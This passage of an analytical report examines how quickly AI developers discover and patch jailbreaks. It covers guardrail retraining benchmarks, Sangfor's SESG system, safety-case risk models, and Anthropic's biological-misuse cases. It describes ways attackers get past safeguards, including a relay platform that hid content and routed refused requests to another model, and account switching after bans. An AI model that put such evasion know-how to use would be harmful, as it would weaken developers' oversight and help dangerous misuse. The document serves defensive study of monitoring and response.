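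Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, averaged across the three target models. Regex also did well on attacks of the same kind but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions, as expected of a filter that looks for particular text.

The generated attacks account for much of the result. Guard fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across both test sets without them, and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. The generated attacks also roughly halved the success rate against the regex and embedding defences.

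All five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system. The increase was small for guard fine-tuning, but the test favoured it. Peng and colleagues had set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level, and they took the harmless training prompts from WildChat, the same collection they used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that the result may be good partly because the classifier had adapted to that collection. The fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak, by comparison, made the classifier flag more harmless coding requests.

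The experiment gives no evidence about whether or how quickly a developer would discover a jailbreak, because the researchers give the defence its examples. They assume that the developer can identify jailbroken answers by analysing them after users have received them, so the discovery lag is zero by design. The benchmark also counts the examples the defence receives rather than the hours that pass. One example is enough for a large improvement, but people may have used the jailbreak a thousand times before the developer sees one.

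Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on finding jailbreaks before malicious users can exploit them. They recommend bug bounties and monitoring, which they expect to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use strategies similar to attackers'. They warn that the method may be inadequate if a single output can cause substantial harm.

### Rapid response on live traffic

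The most detailed later test comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts and answers for its customers' AI models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has updated the guardrail since April 2026. Once staff confirm a new threat, SESG generates about 4,000 training examples, discards faulty ones, concentrates on the kinds of mistake the current guardrail makes, and retrains the guardrail.

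An SESG update takes 16 hours. Staff spend about 2 of them confirming the threat and collecting examples, then the software takes 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 for training. Some threats need a further 8 hours of corrective training. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, including jailbreak techniques and harmful subjects that the guardrail had never covered. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

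The share of jailbreak uses that this improvement prevents depends on the discovery lag. Cutting the fix time from 90 hours to 16 saves about three days, or three uses of a jailbreak that attackers use once a day. Those three uses are 9% of the total if the lag is 30 days and 54% if it is 2 days. Fast repair prevents the same number of uses either way, but when discovery is slow, most of the harm still occurs.

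Sangfor's times, like the benchmark, don't include the lag before a jailbreak is noticed. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so staff collect these techniques from customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums. SESG needs at least 30 examples of a technique before it can start. If a jailbreak is used once a day, that many examples would take 30 days to appear in the traffic, though staff who understand the technique could write more themselves.

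SESG has an automatic detector for new harmful subjects. It measures how far each conversation lies from the guardrail's training data, groups the most unusual ones and shows staff any group of at least 30, so it doesn't flag a subject that comes up only a few times. Staff must confirm every threat before training begins. Ming and colleagues keep this step deliberately, because without it an attacker could corrupt the guardrail by feeding the system misleading examples.

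Ming and colleagues say the pace of updates now depends on how quickly new threats surface and pass release review, rather than on engineering effort. They built the system for the company that sells the product, so they have reason to present its engineering as a solved problem. But their account supports the argument for early discovery, because once repairs take less than a day, finding the threat is one of the main remaining delays.

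*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that retrains itself when a detector marks incoming prompts as unlike its earlier training data. When Ming and colleagues compared it with SESG, the detector never reacted to two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text, so the guardrail never adapted to them. The detector marked only 20–60% of the examples of the other four threats. Retraining was sometimes faster than SESG's, but that didn't help with threats the detector had missed.

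*What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of a game, gives a rough picture of the whole sequence from attack to repair. It followed 12,531 break-ins to accounts that players defended with instructions to an AI model. The attackers used prompt injection, text that makes a model depart from its instructions. The owner returned to the game within a week in only 27% of cases. Of those who returned, 78% had changed their defence by the end of that week, and attacks of the same kind then succeeded less often. So only about 21% of break-ins led to a repair within a week, mainly because the owners were away. The percentages don't apply to AI companies, which watch their products much more closely than idle players watch a game, but in the game too, most of the delay came before anyone started on a repair.

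### What developers promise

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might include fast patching in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours. The new training data can include only jailbreaks that its output classifiers have caught, that someone has reported online, or that a researcher has submitted to its bounty program. A jailbreak that escapes all three may keep working through months of daily updates.

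The safety case allows the developer one month to bring a rising risk back under control. In the main text, the month starts when the developer identifies the risk, but in a footnote it is an arbitrary stand-in for the time needed to notice the risk and mitigate it, which includes the discovery lag. A developer that takes 60 days to notice a jailbreak and 2 days to fix it would meet the main text's deadline but miss the footnote's by about a month.

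Clymer and colleagues also ask the developer to estimate how much the risk could grow over the next month or more if its safeguards suddenly stopped working, and to act while that estimate is still below the limit. This is a sensible way to allow for unnoticed jailbreaks if the chosen period is at least as long as the true exposure window. The developer would need some measurement of its lag to know whether the period is long enough.

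Real developers' promises are less specific. In June, Anthropic promised preliminary mitigations and a round-the-clock reporting team, but these can save time only after some sign of a jailbreak has reached the company. Anthropic's broader aim is to find and fix major jailbreaks with its safety partners before malicious users can exploit them. If it always succeeded, there would be no discovery lag, but the goal has no deadline or published measure of success.

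Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee they will act on a finding, even when it comes from an established testing organisation such as Gleave's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish repair times, but these could mislead if published alone. In the example with a constant use rate, a developer could report a fix time of only two days for a jailbreak that attackers had used for 30 days before the developer noticed.

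### Fixes that block jailbreaks nobody has noticed

One objection to the premise that repair must wait for discovery is that a good fix blocks more than the jailbreak that prompted it. If it also blocks techniques the developer hasn't discovered, it ends their exposure windows even though no one has noticed them.

The evidence for this is fairly strong when the new jailbreak is a close variant of a known one. Peng and colleagues got their 15-fold reduction on versions that were new to the defence. Sangfor's updates also worked on published attacks that resembled its new threats but were not in the training data.

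Updates seem to help less against unrelated techniques. Sangfor's results include each guardrail version's score on threats it had not yet trained on, using F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms into a score out of 100. On a technique that disguises requests with mathematical symbols, the original guardrail scored 58. Five updates for other threats raised this to 69, and the update for the technique itself raised it to 97. Three of the five earlier updates concerned harmful subjects rather than jailbreak techniques, so this is not a thorough test. Still, most of the improvement came only after the developer knew about the technique.

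Where fixes do generalise, they increase the value of early discovery and fast repair equally. Suppose the fix for a known jailbreak would also block two that the developer hasn't noticed, and each of the three is used once a day. Having the fix a day sooner then prevents three uses instead of one, whether the developer gained that day by noticing the known jailbreak sooner or by repairing it faster.

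Generalisation gives a developer a reason to make its fixes broad as well as quick. If each unnoticed jailbreak would otherwise last another 30 days, a fix that also blocked a third jailbreak would prevent more uses than the delay allowed, even if it took up to a week longer to build. The developer can often avoid choosing between speed and breadth by deploying a narrow fix at once and a broader one later.

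### Jailbreaks that take a long time to fix

Another objection is that some jailbreaks have no quick fix, so finding them early may achieve little. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for such cases, and the company's repairs have sometimes taken longer than it hoped. The two-day fix time in the examples is therefore optimistic for at least some jailbreaks.

When a fix takes long enough, halving the fix time prevents more uses than halving the lag, which reverses the result of the first example. If attackers use a jailbreak once a day and the developer needs 30 days to recognise it and another 300 to fix it, there are 330 uses. Halving the lag prevents 15 of them (about 5%), while halving the fix time prevents 150 (about 45%). The argument for concentrating on discovery holds only when the lag is longer than the fix time, or when early discovery lets the developer act before a surge in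 use.

A developer that knows about a jailbreak can reduce its use before a proper fix exists. It can close the accounts of people who use the technique, restrict who has access to the model, or block a whole subject while it works on something more precise. A very broad block can be ready long before a precise one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules so that it blocked fewer harmless requests. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic did this as a precaution at launch, but a developer could also use a broad classifier as an emergency measure against a jailbreak.

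Suppose in the 300-day case the developer puts up a broad block one day after recognising the jailbreak, and the block stops 90% of uses. Attackers use the jailbreak 30 times before recognition, once on the following day, and about 30 times over the remaining 299 days. Total uses fall from 330 to 61, and halving either the lag or the fix time would now prevent about 15 more uses. The block would also stop many harmless requests for about ten months. A developer is more likely to accept this for a jailbreak that helps people build weapons than for one that produces offensive jokes.

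## Rare use with severe consequences

The examples so far assume that people keep using a jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need the jailbreak only ten times and then stop, perhaps before the developer notices.

### The expected wait

Suppose the developer notices any single use of a jailbreak with probability *p*. Noticing here means recognition, not just a flag. If every use has the same chance, it takes 1/*p* uses on average before the developer notices one, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. With *r* uses a day:

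expected wait in days = 1/(*p* × *r*)

At a *p* of 1%, the developer notices after 100 uses on average. That takes about 2.4 hours for a popular jailbreak used 1,000 times a day, and 100 weeks for a private jailbreak that one person uses once a week.

Someone who needs only ten answers will probably finish long before then. The chance that none of the ten uses is noticed is (1 − *p*)^10.

| Chance of noticing each use | Average wait at one use a week | Chance that ten uses all escape notice |
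|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 weeks | 0.90 |
| 5% | 20 weeks | 0.60 |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 0.11 |
| 50% | 2 weeks | 0.001 |

These figures assume that each use has an independent chance of being detected, which is often wrong. One person will tend to disguise requests in the same way, so a classifier that misses the first conversation will probably miss the other nine. Suppose a detector catches 40% of the uses of half of all jailbreaks and never catches the other half. It detects 20% of uses on average, but the chance that ten uses of a given jailbreak all go undetected is about 0.50, rather than the 0.11 that independence would imply. Assuming independence can also understate the chance of detection, because ten mildly suspicious conversations from one account may justify a review that none of them would justify alone.

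The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, which give the developer more chances to notice. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 estimates that the four people who got answers to all eight chemical weapons questions in its public contest each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after seven answers, the last one took at least three more hours. They also had an automatic grader to tell them how good the answers were, which a real attacker would lack. If an attacker makes 200 failed attempts and the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each, the attacker has only a 13% chance of going unnoticed. However, an attacker can skip this stage by buying a finished jailbreak.

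Clustering, change detection and public posts help little when a jailbreak is rarely used. The developer has to detect the misuse in a single conversation or prevent the jailbreak from succeeding the first time.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five research projects that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm.

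| Research | How Anthropic found it | Time spent using Claude | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked a request in May 2026 | Not stated | Nothing for the blocked application; later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Not stated; discovered in May 2026 | Several weeks, thousands of messages | Mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis |
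| How orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Not stated | About an hour | A complete draft grant application |
| Venom toxins | Not stated; account banned in May 2026 | Not stated | Help building a toxin catalogue and design software |
| Redesigning toxins | Not stated; banned in May 2026 | Not stated | Help with computational design and quarterly reports |

In the five cases, the researchers mainly evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and much of what they asked for fell outside what the classifiers were meant to block. None is a clear case of someone using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon, but they are still useful evidence of how this kind of misuse is discovered and how long it can continue.

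In the chikungunya case, staff followed up the blocked request because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. It used a zero-retention service to hide the content and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited documents about it.

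The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If most of them came before Anthropic noticed, it had a very low chance of noticing any one message, although many may have looked harmless. Because Anthropic's stronger models had stricter classifiers, the researcher was confined to two of its weakest models, which limited the help available.

The orthopoxvirus application took about an hour, too little time for a developer to respond with a fix or a ban. Orthopoxviruses include the virus that causes smallpox. The classifiers allowed the request because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade immunity.

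Anthropic and an outside expert read these cases differently. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, calls the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. If specialists can differ this much after a full investigation, a reviewer with one flagged conversation will often need help to judge it, and the user may keep using the jailbreak in the meantime.

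### Reading the gravest alerts first

A developer can raise *p* without improving the detector by having staff read more of its flags. If the detector flags half of all uses and staff read 2% of the flags, *p* is at most 1%. If staff read every flag on biological weapons, *p* can rise to 50% for that subject. In a hypothetical service with 500 such flags a day, each taking five minutes to read, this would take about 42 hours of work a day, or just over five full-time reviewers.

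When staff can't read every alert, severity-first review has them start with the alerts that could matter most. One way to rank alerts is to multiply the chance that each is real by the harm if it is. Suppose one alert has a 50% chance of being a jailbreak that produces insults, with a harm score of 1. Another has a 1% chance of being a jailbreak that gives real help with a pathogen, with a harm score of 10,000. Their expected harms are 0.5 and 100, so staff should read the second alert first, even though it is probably a false alarm.

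Reviewing the most severe cases first delays the review of less severe misuse. Reviewers also need to know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer, and they see more private research, most of it legitimate. A jailbreak that disguises its subject may still get a low severity score and go to the bottom of the queue.

When the live classifiers miss a jailbreak, these alerts have to come from another source. In 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring an important backstop, but in its February 2026 risk report it said it had given this monitoring less emphasis because the results weren't actionable enough. That may be a sensible response to many useless alerts, but it weakens one of the few ways to notice a private jailbreak. Anthropic's later account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards again lists offline monitoring as a layer.

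### Stopping the conversation sooner

Even a review the next morning can come too late if a user asks ten questions in one evening. Suppose the detector flags the second answer. If the developer suspends the account at that first flag, the user gets two answers instead of ten. But if only one flag in 100 is correct, the developer suspends 99 innocent users for each attacker. Some of them may need the model for urgent experiments or a commercial service. A suspension also warns an attacker to change methods. Immediate suspension is therefore easier to justify when it is limited to a narrow set of very dangerous subjects and staff are available to lift it within hours.

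An attacker can limit the effect of suspensions by spreading questions across several accounts, so the developer also needs to link related accounts. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic traced logins to servers also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a ban would have affected all of them. Shared network addresses alone are weak evidence, because strangers at the same university or using the same privacy service may share one. Linking accounts also requires the developer to keep more information about its users.

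### Preventing the first success

Wider blocking margins make it harder to get even one useful answer, and they don't depend on anyone noticing a past conversation, but they also block legitimate scientists more often. In an experiment for the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless material it blocked in one set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more harmless training examples to reduce this side effect.

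Blocking can also send users elsewhere, and in the chikungunya case the platform redirected them automatically. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic was unsure whether blocking everything relevant to new kinds of biological weapons would do more good than harm, because it could also slow beneficial research.

Identity checks let a developer keep wide margins for the public and relax them for scientists it has vetted. Anthropic has allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and a few hundred other users have exemptions. US government users with security clearances have separate access. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees of large organisations instead of to the whole organisation. This limits how many accounts can get unrestricted answers, but anyone who steals an exempt employee's credentials can get them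 without a jailbreak.

After investigating the biological cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because classifiers can't reliably judge a user's intent. But proof of identity doesn't establish intent either. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution and might have passed a check of scientific credentials. The developer would also have to consider who funds the work and what it is for, and some legitimate researchers would lose access because of their country or employer.

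Anthropic says other developers have taken similar steps with their strongest biological capabilities. OpenAI also tries to find jailbreaks before attackers use them, through private bounty campaigns and government tests of its biosecurity safeguards. This can prevent a first use, but only if the testers find the same jailbreak as the attacker.

### When the user already has the answer

Fixing the jailbreak doesn't remove instructions that users have already copied, so searching past logs for those users matters more here than for a jailbreak that produces only offensive text. But if the developer keeps only 30 days of logs, the search will miss anyone who stopped using the jailbreak two months earlier.

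The developer can also search for misuse by who the users are instead of by technique. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so this kind of search exposes many innocent researchers to scrutiny to find a few worrying projects. It can find misuse that involved no jailbreak, but it will miss a lone attacker with no known institution.

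Once a search has identified someone, the developer may need to contact the authorities, who can investigate purchases, visit a laboratory or warn another country. Anthropic's 2025 deployment standard lists escalating to law enforcement as one possible way to limit harm after a breach. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

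Reporting people on weak evidence could ruin an innocent scientist's career or endanger someone under a repressive government, but waiting for proof of intent could let an attack go ahead. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance how much evidence justifies a report, who should receive it and who may approve it. Otherwise staff would have to settle these questions after a dangerous answer had reached the user.

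### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer might decide whether its safeguards are strong enough before any harm occurs. Experts write harmful requests that represent a particular route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each person gets fulfilled after a given amount of work. The developer separately measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban and adds that time to the results.

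Next, experts estimate how many people would attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The annual risk is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *s*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *s*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to find how much risk the model adds.

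Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If someone sends *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, the same progress comes later:

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *s*(*r*/*Q*) without them

In a simplified, invented case, there are 20 attempts a year. Without safeguards, an attempt takes 30 days and then has a 10% chance of success, and 40% of people persist that long. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and only 5% of people persist for 90 days, the number falls to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the safeguards prevent most of the harm even though every one of them can be broken.

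Clymer and colleagues simulate many attempts and make a universal jailbreak available partway through to find out how quickly the developer must respond. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit. They conclude that a one-month response is fast enough. If the month begins only when the developer identifies the problem, the developer has about two months to notice it.

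The developer will probably notice a jailbreak within two months if many novices use it. If one person uses it weekly and *p* is 1%, the chance of noticing it in that time is about 9%. But one person with a private jailbreak normally adds less risk than a jailbreak available to everyone, so total risk may stay below the limit for longer. This argument is weaker if the person is unusually capable, and the model covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

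The evaluation could also overstate how quickly the developer would learn of a jailbreak. During the test, the daily safeguard update also runs whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests, so that nobody can use one jailbreak on the whole set of requests before an update. The developer grades the red-teamers' answers, so it knows when they succeed. If it trains on all those successes, it uses information it wouldn't have about a secret attacker.

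The model assumes that nobody can succeed in less than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave faster threats as an open question.

### Whether rapid response still helps

Rapid response may still defend against rare, severe misuse, despite what the waiting-time model might suggest, mainly because building a weapon takes many steps and the developer may notice partway through. Anthropic's threat model assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, because laboratory work often fails and the person would need help again.

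Suppose an attacker asks 60 questions at a rate of five a week. If *p* is 5%, the developer has a 79% chance of noticing by the 30th question and a 95% chance by the 60th. On average it would notice after 20 questions, or four weeks. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If the fix took ten days, the attacker would have about 27 of the 60 answers by then. If *p* is 1%, the developer's chance of noticing falls to 26% by the 30th question and 45% by the 60th, so the attacker would probably finish unnoticed.

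The reply is stronger when jailbroken answers are poor, because the attacker has to ask more questions. In Anthropic's contest, answers that passed scored an average of 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. But participants usually moved on once they passed, so a more patient attacker might have obtained better answers.

Noticing a jailbreak quickly gives less protection when the attacker can gather everything at the start. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might produce a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. One of its trials suggests how much help an attacker could get in a short time. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Every participant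 still made critical errors, so a real attacker might have needed to return for corrections. The trial doesn't show how many would have done so or whether they could have found the corrections elsewhere.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find a highly effective universal jailbreak well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly do. This is less reassuring if the attacker is a specialist, or has only a few questions and so may not need a universal jailbreak.

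Noticing the attacker midway also helps only if the developer can stop them from getting more answers, which is hard if they can switch to a new account, a reworded jailbreak or another company's model. Rapid response is therefore most useful against an attacker who still needs many answers that are hard to get elsewhere. If the first few answers are enough, the developer has to block them while the model is writing them.
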